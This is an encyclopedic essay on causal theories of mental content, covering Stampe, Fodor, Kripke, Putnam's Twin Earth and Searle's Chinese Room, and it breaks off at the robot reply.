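# How Thoughts Come to Be About Things: Causal Theories of Mental Content and the Chinese Room

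## What it is for a thought to be about something

In the philosophy of mind, causal theories of mental content explain how thoughts come to be about things by what causes them. When someone looks out of the window and thinks that there is a dog in the garden, something physical happens in their brain, and it is far from obvious how that event can be about a dog. Causal theorists answer that it is about dogs because dogs cause events of that kind in the right way. Dennis Stampe, Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor developed this idea from the late 1970s on, and much of the debate since then has been over what counts as "the right way". Other philosophers look for the answer inside the head, in the rules that govern a thinker's inner symbols or in the part those symbols play in thinking. Both sides have had to address the Chinese Room, John Searle's 1980 thought experiment about a man who answers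 questions in Chinese by following rules for the characters, without understanding any Chinese.

Suppose that whenever a certain person thinks of dogs, the same physical item occurs in her brain, perhaps the firing of a particular set of neurons. Philosophers call such an item a *mental symbol* and write its name in quotation marks, so "dog" is the item in her brain and dogs are the animals. "Dog" could have stood for foxes, or for nothing, so what fact about the world makes it stand for dogs?

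### Intentionality and content

Philosophers call aboutness *intentionality*. Intending to walk the dog is only one example of a state with this property. Believing that the dog is hungry and wanting it to stop barking also have it. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, defines intentionality as the feature of certain mental states that makes them about objects and states of affairs in the world. He excludes anxiety and depression that have no particular object.

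The modern discussion goes back to Franz Brentano, who argued in 1874 that every mental phenomenon has an object (in love something is loved, in desire something is desired) and that this separates the mental from the physical. He called this "intentional inexistence", a phrase that misleads most readers. Crane's *Brentano on intentionality* explains that the object exists *in* the mental act, and that Brentano was not worrying about thoughts of things that don't exist. The objects he had in mind were appearances such as colours and sounds, so he was not asking how thoughts can be about animals outside the mind. Causal theorists use his term to ask that question.

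By 1911 Brentano had changed his mind on a point that matters more to causal theories, and concluded that thinking is at most similar to a relation. If one house is larger than another, both houses must exist, but a person can think of something that doesn't exist. Causation requires both the cause and the effect to exist, so a thought about a unicorn is awkward for a causal theory.

The *content* of a thought is what it is about or what it says, for instance that there is a dog here. Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, a critical survey of the rival theories, uses "content" as a loose name for whatever underlies aboutness, reference and truth. He separates the question of why a state has any meaning at all from the question of why it has the particular meaning it has. The theories he examines mainly address the second question, such as why "dog" means dog and not fox.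 Psychologists, he points out, mostly use the notion of content and leave the explanation for later. He follows Dennett in calling this a loan. If nobody can supply the explanation, the psychology that relies on content is in trouble too.

### Symbols in the head

Most causal theorists assume that thinking uses a system of inner symbols, which Fodor called the language of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes this language as having words that combine into sentences, whose meanings depend on the words and how they fit together. For example, a mental word for whales and a mental word for mammals can help make up a sentence that means that whales are mammals. To believe this is to have the sentence in one's "belief box", which means that the sentence serves as a premise in reasoning and works together with desires to produce action.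 William of Ockham set out a version of the idea around 1323, and Fodor revived it in 1975 because, he argued, the best psychological theories of the time already relied on such symbols. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, describe it as a thesis about the structure of mental representations, but structure alone does not settle what the words stand for.

A symbol in this sense is a repeatable type. Each occurrence is a *token*, and to token "dog" is to have that symbol occur in the mind. Someone who thinks of dogs twice has tokened the same symbol twice.

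Not every belief corresponds to a symbol in the believer. Daniel Dennett, reviewing Fodor's book, described a chess program that, according to a rival designer, thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful, since an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board, but no symbol in the program meant *get the queen out early*. Fodor replied that a system can follow a rule without consulting it. His claim covers only thoughts that play a causal role as steps in thinking.

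*Syntax* is the shape and arrangement of symbols, and *semantics* is what they mean. A computer processes symbols by their syntax. If someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", it prints "4", but in Searle's view it does not know that "4" means 4. He calls symbols "formal" when one can identify them entirely by their shapes.

### Borrowed and original meaning

The sign "%" means percent, and a red octagon means that drivers must stop, because people have settled on using them that way. Nobody had to agree on what a belief that forty percent of dogs snore would be about, and a person could think about percentages before anyone had invented a sign for them. Philosophers say that the sign has *derived* intentionality and the belief has *original* intentionality. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, say that causal theorists usually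 take this distinction for granted. These theorists are trying to explain original intentionality.

In *Mental Representation and Meaning*, a chapter of his book, Cummins quotes a short argument from John Haugeland that some meaning has to be original. The word "horse" means a kind of animal only because English speakers mean that by it. If thoughts got their meaning in the same way, they would get it from thoughts, which is circular.

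Adams and Aizawa doubt that thought gets its content from public language. Thinking creatures appear to have evolved before systems of communication did, infants seem to represent a good deal before they can speak, and some animals that think may have no communication system rich enough to give their thoughts content.

Dennett rejects the distinction altogether. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), he imagines an American drinks machine with a device that enters a certain state whenever it accepts a quarter. The device also accepts some worthless slugs, and we call that a mistake only because the machine's owners want quarters. He then imagines the machine being shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and metal. Once the new owners have chosen the machine to collect quarter-balboas, the same state is correct for those coins and an American quarter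 counts as a slug, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

Everyone in the debate accepts this about drinks machines. Dennett extends it to people, saying that there is no deeper fact about what our states mean than the facts about what they are for. Fodor, Searle and Dretske all think there is one. (Dennett had supposed that Fodor agreed with him, until Fodor told him the example was irrelevant because Searle was right about artifacts.) If Dennett is correct, some causal theorists are looking for a fact that does not exist. But the drinks machine example doesn't show that he is correct, because his opponents already grant that an artifact's states get their meaning from its users. They dispute the step from machines to people.

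### Smoke, measles and mistakes

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguishes two senses of the verb "mean". In "Those spots mean measles", the meaning is *natural*. If *x* naturally means that *p*, then *p* is true, so one cannot add "but he hasn't got measles". Likewise, smoke in a forest naturally means fire only if there is a fire. In "Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full", the meaning is *non-natural* and can be false, so one can add "but it isn't full, the conductor has made a mistake". Non-natural meaning can also be put in quotation marks. The rings mean "the bus is full", but nobody would say that the spots meant "he has measles".

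Thoughts can be false too. A woman glimpses a fox at dusk and thinks that there is a dog by the fence. Her thought is false because it is about a dog, and the animal is a fox. Applying a symbol to something it does not mean is *misrepresentation*. If "dog" meant dog in the way that smoke means fire, misrepresentation would be impossible, because her symbol could not have meant that there was a dog by the fence when there was none. A theory of thought that does not allow for error therefore describes the wrong kind of meaning.

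Thoughts can be false, as sentences can, but they do not derive their meaning from something else, as sentences do. Adams and Aizawa, in their *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, classify smoke and tree rings as natural and underived, the symbols of formal logic as non-natural and derived, and thoughts as non-natural and underived. The causal theorist has to start from something like the link between smoke and fire and explain how thoughts can be mistaken, which is harder than it looks.

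We might try to use Grice's own account of non-natural meaning. He held, roughly, that a person means something by an utterance when she intends it to affect an audience through their recognising that intention. Suppose I show Mr X a photograph of his wife with another man. It will affect him whether or not he grasps why I am showing it to him, so on Grice's view I have not meant anything by it. If I draw him a picture of the same scene, the effect depends on his seeing that I want to tell him something, so I have meant something by the drawing.

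Grice's theory may be a good account of how people tell each other things, but it cannot explain how thoughts come to be about things, because it relies on intentions, which are themselves about things. Cummins adds that people do not use their mental symbols to tell anyone anything, and are not even aware of many of them. Extending the theory to these symbols would mean filling the brain with small agents that have communicative intentions of their own.

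Grice considered a causal theory of meaning and rejected it. People tend to put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance, and onlookers tend to conclude that they are going to one, yet putting on the coat does not non-naturally mean that one is going dancing. Grice was objecting to a theory about signs between people, so his objection does not apply directly to symbols in one person's head. It still gives reason to think that reliable causes and effects are common and that most of them mean nothing in the sense that allows for error.

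### What a naturalistic theory may use

Causal theorists want a *naturalistic* theory, one that explains aboutness without using meaning, aboutness or any related notion. It is true that "dog" means dog because the thoughts in which it occurs are about dogs, but this doesn't help, because it leaves aboutness unexplained. *Has content been naturalized?* reports that Fodor's version of the rule excludes expressions such as "refers to", "denotes" and "means that". Physics treats properties like charge and spin as basic, and nobody expects aboutness to be added to them. So anyone who thinks that thoughts really are about things ought to be able to say, in other terms, what this aboutness consists in.

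To explain what a thought is about, theorists may appeal to causes, laws of nature, statistical correlations, and facts about what would have happened if things had gone differently. Many add biological function, since a biologist can say what a heart is for without treating the heart as a symbol. They cannot pick out the right causes of "dog" as the ones at work when the thinker *correctly* tokens it, because correctness already depends on what "dog" means. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adams and Aizawa identify this as the recurring weakness, since attempts to separate the causes that fix content from other causes often risk reintroducing semantic notions. They add that anyone who built a genuinely thinking robot would have to give some of its inner parts content through physical conditions alone.

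### Why resemblance fails

A much older idea is that a thought of a dog is about dogs because it is like a dog. As Cummins reconstructs its appeal, we cannot have actual dogs in our minds, so we need something to stand in for them, and it is hard to see how a stand-in could be useful unless it was like the real thing. The scholastics held that the mind takes on the same forms as the thing it perceives, while Berkeley and Hume spoke of images.

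Resemblance, however, is symmetric in a way that meaning is not. If the symbol "dog" resembles dogs, then dogs resemble the symbol to the same degree, but they do not mean it. A defender could say that meaning is resemblance plus something that gives it a direction, such as the thinker's using one thing to stand for the other. But then the addition, rather than resemblance, explains meaning, and how a thinker uses one thing to stand for another is what needed explaining.

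Resemblance also holds in too many cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives Nelson Goodman's example of an image of Gandhi, which resembles everyone who looks like Gandhi, but a thought about Gandhi is not about his lookalikes. Stampe similarly pointed out that a photograph of one identical twin is not a photograph of her sister, though it resembles both.

Cummins's further objections are more serious when the symbol is a piece of brain. When someone looks at a red rubber ball, nothing red, round and rubbery appears in her head. A weaker likeness, such as a cartoon cat's to a cat, doesn't solve the problem, because a cartoon cat has no fur and only looks furry *to us*. Looking like something to somebody requires a mind that already represents things.

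Resemblance also makes generality hard to explain. An image of a dog resembles some dogs more than others, and a shaggy one fits a greyhound badly, so it is hard to see how it could mean any dog at all. There is again too little room for mistakes, since a picture of a dog bad enough to look more like a fox would, on this theory, be a picture of a fox. Goodman thought that even ordinary pictures do not represent by resemblance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman’s Aesthetics* (2005), he took them to work like labels, so that the eagle printed beside a dictionary entry refers to each eagle.

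### Program, role or cause

If likeness does not connect "dog" to dogs, something else must. On the *formal account*, anything that runs the right program has thoughts with content, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. The program operates on symbols by their shapes alone. Searle called the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands "strong AI", and he devised the Chinese Room to refute it.

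For *inner-role* theorists, "dog" means dog because of its links to the thinker's other states. It leads to "animal", it tends to follow "barks", and it leads, together with a wish to play, to a decision to throw a stick. Cummins gives the reasoning behind this view. Functionalists hold that a mental state is the state it is because of its role in the whole system. Mental representations are the ones they are because of their contents, so content must depend on role.

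Causal theorists hold that what a thought is about depends on how it is causally connected to things outside the thinker. A physiologist who finds a structure in a frog's visual cortex that fires when something moves in front of the frog will call it a motion detector, and, as Cummins puts the intuition, what else could make it one? Similarly, "dog" means dog because dogs cause tokens of it, or because some law connects the two. A system could then run a program perfectly, with all the right links among its symbols, and still have no thoughts about dogs, because nothing connected those symbols to dogs. The problem for this view is that a fox by a fence, mistaken for a dog, can also cause a token of "dog". The causal theorist has to explain why the fox doesn't count without appealing to meaning.

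## 1975 to 1980: meaning moves outside the head

Philosophers began to connect meaning with causes by thinking about proper names. Until the 1970s most of them held that a name refers to whoever fits a description in the speaker's mind, so that "Gödel" refers to whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures given in January 1970, argued that speakers are often too ignorant or too mistaken for this to work. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist, which doesn't distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann, can still use the name to talk about Feynman. If it turned out that Gödel had stolen the proof from an unknown man called Schmidt, people who had been saying "Gödel" would still have been talking about Gödel, not Schmidt.

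Kripke's own picture starts with an "initial baptism", in which somebody names a thing by pointing at it or describing it. The astronomer Le Verrier, if the story is right, named Neptune before anyone had seen it, describing it as the planet that was disturbing the orbits of others. Other people pick up the name from the namer, and still others from them, forming a chain of use that connects a present-day speaker to the thing itself. She refers to that thing even if she knows hardly anything about it. A hearer joins the chain only if he intends to use the name for the same thing as the person he got it from. If he gives the name "Napoleon" to his pet aardvark because he likes the sound, he starts a new chain.

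That intention is a problem for anyone who wants to explain thought in the same way. Kripke insisted that a theory of reference must not be circular. He rejected the proposal that "Socrates" means *the individual called "Socrates"* because we would learn from it only that the speaker refers to the man he refers to. But the people in Kripke's own chain already have intentions about names, and the person who performs the baptism can already think of the thing being named. In Hans Kamp's more recent version of the theory, the chains run through representations in users' minds, each labelled with the name. So Kripke explains how people who can already think pass reference along to one another. Later causal theorists took from him the idea that a person can refer to something because of a history she knows nothing about.

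### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, made a similar case about ordinary nouns such as "water". The *extension* of a term is the set of things it is true of, so the extension of "rabbit" is all the rabbits. Putnam argued that two people can be in exactly the same psychological state and still use a word with different extensions.

Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours, except that the liquid that fills its lakes, falls as rain and quenches thirst is not H2O. It is a different compound, with a long formula he shortens to XYZ, and nobody can tell it from water without a laboratory. People there speak English and call it "water". In 1750, before either planet had the chemistry to tell the two liquids apart, Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact double on Twin Earth, with the same feelings, the same words running through his head and the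 same beliefs about the stuff he calls "water". Yet Oscar's word is true of H2O, while his twin's is true of XYZ. Since the two men are the same inside, what is inside them cannot be enough to settle the word's extension, the set of things it is true of.

An opponent can argue that "water" did not yet exclude XYZ in 1750. Perhaps it applied to any clear, drinkable liquid and narrowed only with the development of chemistry. Putnam replies that someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" is defining water as anything that is the same liquid as the sample, not as anything that looks like it. The speaker assumes that the sample is the same liquid as most of what people around him call water, and would withdraw the definition if the glass turned out to hold gin. Whether two samples are the same liquid is a question for research, so an Englishman of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would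 have made a mistake that nobody at the time could have detected. The rest of the argument depends on this account of how speakers use the word.

The example has a small flaw. A human body is mostly water, so a man full of XYZ is not an exact duplicate of Oscar. Putnam's other cases largely avoid this problem. In one, Twin Earthians make their pots out of molybdenum and call it "aluminum". Ordinary buyers on the two planets could be in the same state of mind and still be talking about different metals, although a metallurgist could easily tell the metals apart. Putnam also admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of one is the same as his concept of the other, yet his "elm" still refers to elms. He concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head."

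Searle disagreed. On his view, Oscar's idea of water is the idea of whatever has the same structure as the stuff that causes *these* experiences, where "these" refers to Oscar's own. His twin has the same kind of idea about the twin's own experiences, so what is in each head picks out a different liquid. Wenzel's *Where After All Are the Meanings?* defends Searle's answer. The answer keeps meaning in the head by assuming that Oscar's idea can be about his experiences, which is the sort of fact that causal theorists hope to explain.

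In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam later allowed that how much the difference matters depends on what one is doing. When he translates a Twin Earthian's remark about a glass of water, he uses the word "water" and adds a footnote about XYZ only if his purpose calls for one. He still thinks a dictionary writer should count the difference in extension as a difference in meaning.

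### Wide and narrow content

Putnam called a psychological state *narrow* if being in it requires only that the subject exist, and *wide* if it requires something else to exist too. Jealousy of a rival is wide, because the rival has to exist. Philosophers soon applied the distinction to content. *Wide content* depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. When Oscar thinks that water is wet, his thought is true only if H2O is wet, and his twin's is true only if XYZ is, so the two thoughts differ in wide content. *Narrow content* is whatever content two people must share if they are exactly alike inside, wherever they live.

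The encyclopedia article *Content, Mental* gives two reasons for believing in narrow content. The twins seem to have the same mental life, which is hard to explain if their thoughts have no content in common. Their thoughts also seem to have the same effects, since each man goes to the well when he is thirsty. If content explains what they do, it ought to be content that they share. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to say what this content is. The English sentence "water is wet" is about H2O, so we can't use it to state what the twins both think. And if sharing a narrow content required identical brains, probably no two people would ever have shared one. Fodor defended narrow content in the 1980s and later gave it up.

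Wide content suits a causal theorist, because H2O has caused Oscar's tokens of "water" and XYZ has not. Yet XYZ *would* cause them if he came across it, and the theorist has to explain why this doesn't count. (Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory does so by considering what would happen if Oscar could tell the two liquids apart.)

### Brains in a vat

Putnam drew a further consequence in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He began by rejecting resemblance as an explanation of representation. Resemblance isn't even necessary, since the printed name "Winston Churchill" represents Churchill without looking like him.

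In Putnam's thought experiment, all of us are and always have been brains in a vat, and a machine feeds our nerve endings the signals that a body would have sent. *External Reference and Residual Magic* describes this as a community of brains whose internal states are identical to ours. When one of them thinks "there is a tree", it is not thinking about trees, because no tree has ever had anything to do with its thoughts. At most it is thinking about whatever in the machine produces its tree-like experiences. The same goes for "brain" and "vat", so when it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it is not thinking that it is a brain in a vat, and what it does think is false. Putnam concluded that "we are brains in a vat" cannot be true, whoever thinks it.

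The argument covers only brains that have always been in vats, because a brain put in a vat last week would still have had years of contact with trees. It also depends on the causal constraint on reference, which many philosophers thought created a problem of its own. If the meaning of a person's words depends on causes that she can't check from the inside, she might not know what she means. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, argues that a causal theory does not have this consequence. Tyler Burge replied to the same worry that the judgement "I am now thinking that water is wet" makes itself true, because nobody can make it without thinking that water is wet. *Content, Mental* accepts this but notes that few of the thoughts we seem to know we are having take this form.

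### Stampe's photograph

Kripke and Putnam were writing about words, and their accounts relied on speakers who could already think. In *Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation* (1977), Dennis Stampe tried to explain representation itself by causation. In his example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when one twin is photographed, the picture is of her and not of her sister, even if it is a bad likeness, because she was involved in the right way in producing it.

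"The right way" is hard to define, because other things, such as the film and the photographer, also help cause the photograph. Similarly, dogs cause tokens of "dog", but a blow to the head might cause one too, and "dog" does not mean a blow to the head. Stampe saw that a causal theorist has to separate the causes that fix content from the accidental ones.

He proposed to do this by asking what would cause the representation if conditions were right. A tree usually adds one ring a year. If the weather was normal throughout a tree's life, being twelve years old would cause it to have twelve rings, so twelve rings represent twelve years. Stampe calls the conditions that have to hold *fidelity conditions*. They also allow for error. After a year of drought without growth, a thirteen-year-old tree may have only twelve rings, which misrepresent its age. Similarly, "dog" would mean dog because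 dogs cause it in good light and at a reasonable distance. The woman who took a fox for a dog at dusk was outside those conditions, so the fox is not part of what "dog" means.

Elsewhere Stampe proposed that an object represents a situation if we could come to know the situation from it, supposing it was faithful. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, found this hard to apply to false sentences. Suppose Tom is Swiss and somebody says "Tom is Armenian". On Stampe's account, the sentence misrepresents the fact that Tom is Swiss. If Tom had been Armenian, the sentence would have been faithful, but to a different fact. If the sentence had meant that Tom is Swiss, it would have been faithful to the right fact, but its meaning would have changed while what it represented stayed the same. Such a theory of representation would therefore not be a theory of meaning.

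### Why normal conditions are not enough

The appeal to normal conditions excludes tokens of "dog" caused by LSD, a blow to the head or a fox in fog. If someone mistakes foxes for dogs even in full daylight, a defender can say that she has no symbol for dogs, only one for members of the dog family. But other unwanted causes remain even in normal conditions. A dog causes "dog" by way of a pattern on the retina, so a defender must explain why "dog" doesn't mean that pattern. Asking someone what kind of animal Fido is may also cause a token of "dog".

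It is also unclear what separates a cause from a background condition. Fodor considers a coin in his pocket whose diameter changes with temperature. If his body temperature is constant, the diameter varies with the air temperature, and if the air temperature is constant, it varies with his body temperature. Nothing makes one of these what the coin represents and the other a background condition. We know that a thermometer represents air temperature only because people make thermometers to measure it. Similarly, nothing said so far rules out that "dog" means *dog in good light*.

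Even if "dog" does mean dog when conditions are normal, that leaves open what it means when they are not, which is when mistakes happen. In one of Stampe's cases, insects bore the rings into a stump. If things had been normal, Fodor points out, the rings would have represented the tree's age. It doesn't follow that *these* rings misrepresent its age instead of representing the insect damage. Likewise, that "dog" would have meant dog in daylight doesn't settle what it meant at dusk.

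Stampe hinted at a remedy. He suggested that for living things and for language, the fidelity conditions might be those in which a system is functioning well. Fodor agreed that this would help. If tree rings were Mother Nature's calendar, a wrong ring would still be a record of the tree's age, because recording age would be its purpose. But a calendar gets its purpose from its maker's intentions, so a causal theorist needs functions that nobody intended, like the heart's. Even with such functions, if "dog" means whatever causes it when the thinker's cognitive mechanisms are working normally, beliefs that she forms in that way can't be false. Fodor was willing to accept this in 1984. This is hard to accept, since careful people with healthy brains do seem to have false beliefs.

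### Fodor's formality condition

Fodor's *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), which Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*, argued that psychologists should not study how thoughts relate to the world. "Methodological solipsism" is Putnam's name for the policy of admitting only narrow states into psychology. Putnam thought that three centuries of failure counted against this policy. Fodor took the failures to include everybody from Locke and Kant to Freud and Chomsky, and answered, "I should have such failures."

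Fodor's argument rests on the *formality condition*, which is that mental processes have access only to the formal properties of mental representations. Formal properties are those, such as shape and arrangement, that one can specify without mentioning truth, reference or meaning. Fodor admits that this is vague, but it has definite consequences. Suppose that the senses work like devices that type symbols onto a computer's tape. The computer's processing depends only on what is on the tape, so it would run the same way if a demon typed the same symbols and they were all false.

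Terry Winograd's program of the early 1970s came close to this situation. It discussed a world of blocks in something like English and reported on how it had moved them, but there were no blocks, only a memory that the programmer had arranged as if there were. Fodor calls it "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". He also imagines a machine that answers a question about pitchers by printing that Robin Roberts won 28 games. The programmer may take this as a statement about Roberts, but that interpretation plays no part in how the machine works, so the machine has not referred to him. Searle's Chinese Room appeared later the same year in the same journal.

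Fodor accepts the condition for people mainly because what someone does depends on how she represents things to herself. Oedipus courts Jocasta when he thinks of her as "Jocasta". He would behave very differently if he thought of the same woman as "my Mum". A psychologist who classified his thoughts by whom they refer to would miss what explains his behaviour. Fodor adds that the only way to follow the rule "do this if it is raining" is to follow the rule "do this if you believe it is raining". The two rules require different actions when the belief is false, but a thinker can act on the truth only through her beliefs.

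Fodor accepted that thoughts are related to the world, but denied that there could be a useful science of this relation. When he thinks that Robin Roberts won 28 games, something about how he and Roberts are causally situated must make the thought about Roberts, since no formal operation could. But a law connecting thoughts about salt with salt would have to describe salt in terms that occur in laws, such as "NaCl", and only chemists can supply these. For most of the things people think about, no science has supplied such terms. Psychologists would therefore have to wait until all the other sciences were complete before they could study the relation.

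Fodor's argument is a reason not to expect a detailed psychology of how people are connected with salt and pencils, but it does not show that causal theories of content are impossible. A philosopher can say in general what relation makes a symbol stand for a thing without a scientific description of each thing. She can say that "salt" stands for whatever has that relation to the word, without knowing salt's chemistry. Fodor was soon working on a causal theory himself.

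### Block and Bromberger's objection

Block and Bromberger, in *States' rights*, published with Fodor's paper, objected that mental processes do not operate on representations alone. Believing that Marvin is melancholy and hoping that he is involve the same representation but have different effects, so what a process does depends on the state as well as on the symbol in it. If so, they argued, a single symbol could have different contents at different times. They imagined a mind with an internal clock, in which the form "bank" has the role of a word for a place with money on Mondays and of a word for the side of a river on Tuesdays. More realistically, the symbol's role might depend on context. Such a symbol would be a counterexample to Fodor's claim that thoughts can differ in content only if they involve formally different representations.

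Fodor could answer that the clock reading is part of the symbol's form, so that there are really two symbols. Block and Bromberger anticipated this answer and said it would make his claim nearly trivial, since any inner difference that mattered would then count as a difference in form. Fodor gave it anyway, arguing that the formality condition requires only that we identify symbols without mentioning their meanings, and that how finely we divide them depends on the best theory. This saves the condition, but it means we can no longer tell a symbol's form just from its shape.

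They also asked why Fodor included "meaning" on his list of things that mental processes cannot respond to, when his arguments dealt only with truth and reference. He conceded that he had no argument for including it. He hoped that a symbol's inferential role, together with a theory of truth and reference, would supply all the content that psychologists need. Inferential role depends on what goes on inside the head, so he still had a use for the inner-role account that he later attacked.

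### Form inside, causes outside

Fodor now held both that thinking is computation over symbols identified by their form and that symbols get their content from how the thinker is connected with the world. These claims are compatible because they answer different questions. The steps from "dog" to "animal" can be the same whether a dog or a demon caused the first symbol, but the cause determines whether the thought is about dogs.

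Psychologists explain behaviour by content when they say, for example, that someone ran because she thought there was a dog. But if only the form of her symbol made her run, it is not clear how its being about dogs helps to explain her running. Jacob (1993), in *Fodor, la psychologie scientifique et les attributions de croyance*, asks whether the formality condition is compatible with psychological laws that refer to content, and Devitt (1991) gives his verdict in his title, *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*. In 1980 Fodor answered that differences in content go along with differences in form, so a psychologist can speak of either. If content is wide, Twin Earth is a counterexample, because the twins' symbols have the same form but different contents. Fodor therefore needed narrow content.

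Fodor's doubts about laws also conflicted with his later causal theory. In 1980 he wrote that there are no laws about pencils as pencils, only laws that cover them under some physical description. But the theory he published in 1987 says that a symbol means cow because it is a law that cows cause the symbol.

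## 1980: Searle's Chinese Room, the robot reply and Fodor's answer

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle asked whether a computer that processes symbols by their form alone understands anything. The paper appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which had just published Fodor's paper on methodological solipsism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* counts 27 researchers who commented on Searle's paper in the journal. Fodor was one of them, and Searle replied in the same issue.

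### The man in the room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, most people will say that he didn't, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script", which held information about what usually happens in restaurants.

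Supporters of strong AI held that such a machine literally understands the story, and that its program explains how people understand stories. Searle rejected both claims, though he had no objection to what he called weak AI, the use of computers as tools for testing ideas about the mind. He suggested that one way to test a theory of the mind is to imagine what it would be like if one's own mind worked as the theory says, so he imagined doing the computer's job himself.

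Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and isn't confident that he could tell it from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. He also has rules in English, which he understands, for matching characters in one batch with characters in another by their shapes, and for choosing which characters to hand back when he gets the third batch. The people outside call the first batch the script, the second the story and the third the questions. They call his rules the program and the characters he hands back the answers, though he doesn't know this. After a while he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

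The same people also give him stories and questions in English, and he answthose as any English speaker would. From outside, the two sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English stories. When he answers in Chinese, he does everything that Schank's computer does, so running the program can't be enough for understanding.

Searle thought his objection applied to every program, because a person could follow the rules of any program in the same way as Schank's. This was his reply to several commentators who thought that a better program would understand, and Searle (1993), in *The Failures of Computationalism*, was still saying so thirteen years later. He also refused to treat whether the computer understands as a question of degree. He understood French less well than English, and German less well than French, but he didn't understand Chinese at all, and he thought that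 the computer likewise understood no language at all.

The example is a weaker objection to the claim that programs explain human understanding. Searle admits that he has not shown this claim to be false, since the example does not rule out that some program is part of what happens when he reads English. He says only that nobody has given a reason to believe it.

Others had imagined people doing a computer's work before Searle. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of instructions in ordinary language that someone could follow without knowing the game. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. In Searle's version one man does all the work, and he can tell us whether he understands.

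According to the *systems reply*, the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does, including the rules, the scratch paper and the stored characters. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of this, do the work in his head and leave the room. Nothing in the system would then be outside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. John McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) compares the memorised process and the man who carries it out to Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde. Mr Hyde, the man, doesn't understand Chinese, but under certain further conditions Dr Jekyll does. Searle had written that the system could not understand if the man didn't, because it was only a part of him. That is a weak argument, since a part can have properties that the whole lacks, and in his replies to the commentators he said he was not assuming that a second mind in his head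 would be impossible. His better argument is that the process, like the man, has a rule that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle", but nothing that connects either of them with hamburgers.

### Three premises

Searle presented the argument again in a 1984 book, *Minds, Brains and Science*, and he came to state it as a short deduction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives the version of 1990, which has three premises:

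1. Programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself does not constitute semantics and is not sufficient for it.

Searle concludes that programs do not constitute minds and are not sufficient for them.

The first premise is about what a program is. A program specifies what to do with symbols of certain shapes, and the same program can run on silicon or, in another of Searle's examples, on water pipes that a man controls by turning taps. A machine running the program also has a weight and a temperature, but these are not part of the program. The second premise is only that thoughts are about things.

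The room supports the third premise. The man has all the syntax that any program could give him, but according to Searle he gets no semantics from it. According to the subtitle of *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990), a program only manipulates symbols, whereas a brain attaches meaning to them.

SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university lecture notes, also supports the third premise by arguing that the same syntax allows infinitely many interpretations. A program that adds one to a total each time it receives a signal runs the same way whether people use it to count dogs, coins or votes, and nothing in its rules makes it a count of dogs. This argument doesn't depend on whether the man in the room understands anything, so the systems reply doesn't affect it. (Searle later argued that even syntax depends on an observer.) Someone who thinks that content comes from a symbol's inner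 role can still doubt that a system as complicated as a human mind would allow so many interpretations.

Paul and Patricia Churchland objected in 1990 that the room supports the third premise only because it is so unlike a brain. If a great many people worked at once, each doing a tiny part of the processing as neurons do, we wouldn't expect any one of them to understand the whole. Searle answered with a Chinese gym full of English speakers working in parallel, and said that obviously no one in it understands Chinese, and neither does the whole company. The Churchlands would accept this about each person but dispute it about the whole company, and for that claim Searle offers little more than his conviction that it is obvious.

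Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is only that running a program does not guarantee a mind. Things that run programs could still have minds, and Searle himself says that people run any number of programs and can think. Something besides the program must make the difference, and he thinks it is the brain's causal powers. Anything else that produces intentionality would need powers equal to the brain's, by which he means only powers sufficient to produce intentionality. He calls this a trivial consequence of the fact that brains produce it. Whether something made of different materials could have such powers is, he says, an empirical question, like whether a chemistry without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

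A causal theorist can agree with Searle up to this point, saying that syntax alone doesn't make a symbol mean hamburger and that the symbol's connection with hamburgers has to be added.

### The robot reply

Searle had heard a suggestion of this kind at Yale, and he calls it the *robot reply*. Suppose a computer inside a robot controls a television camera, which lets the robot do something like seeing, and arms and legs, which let it walk about, hammer nails, eat and drink. According to the reply, such a robot would really understand things, unlike Schank's computer, which only takes in symbols and prints out others.

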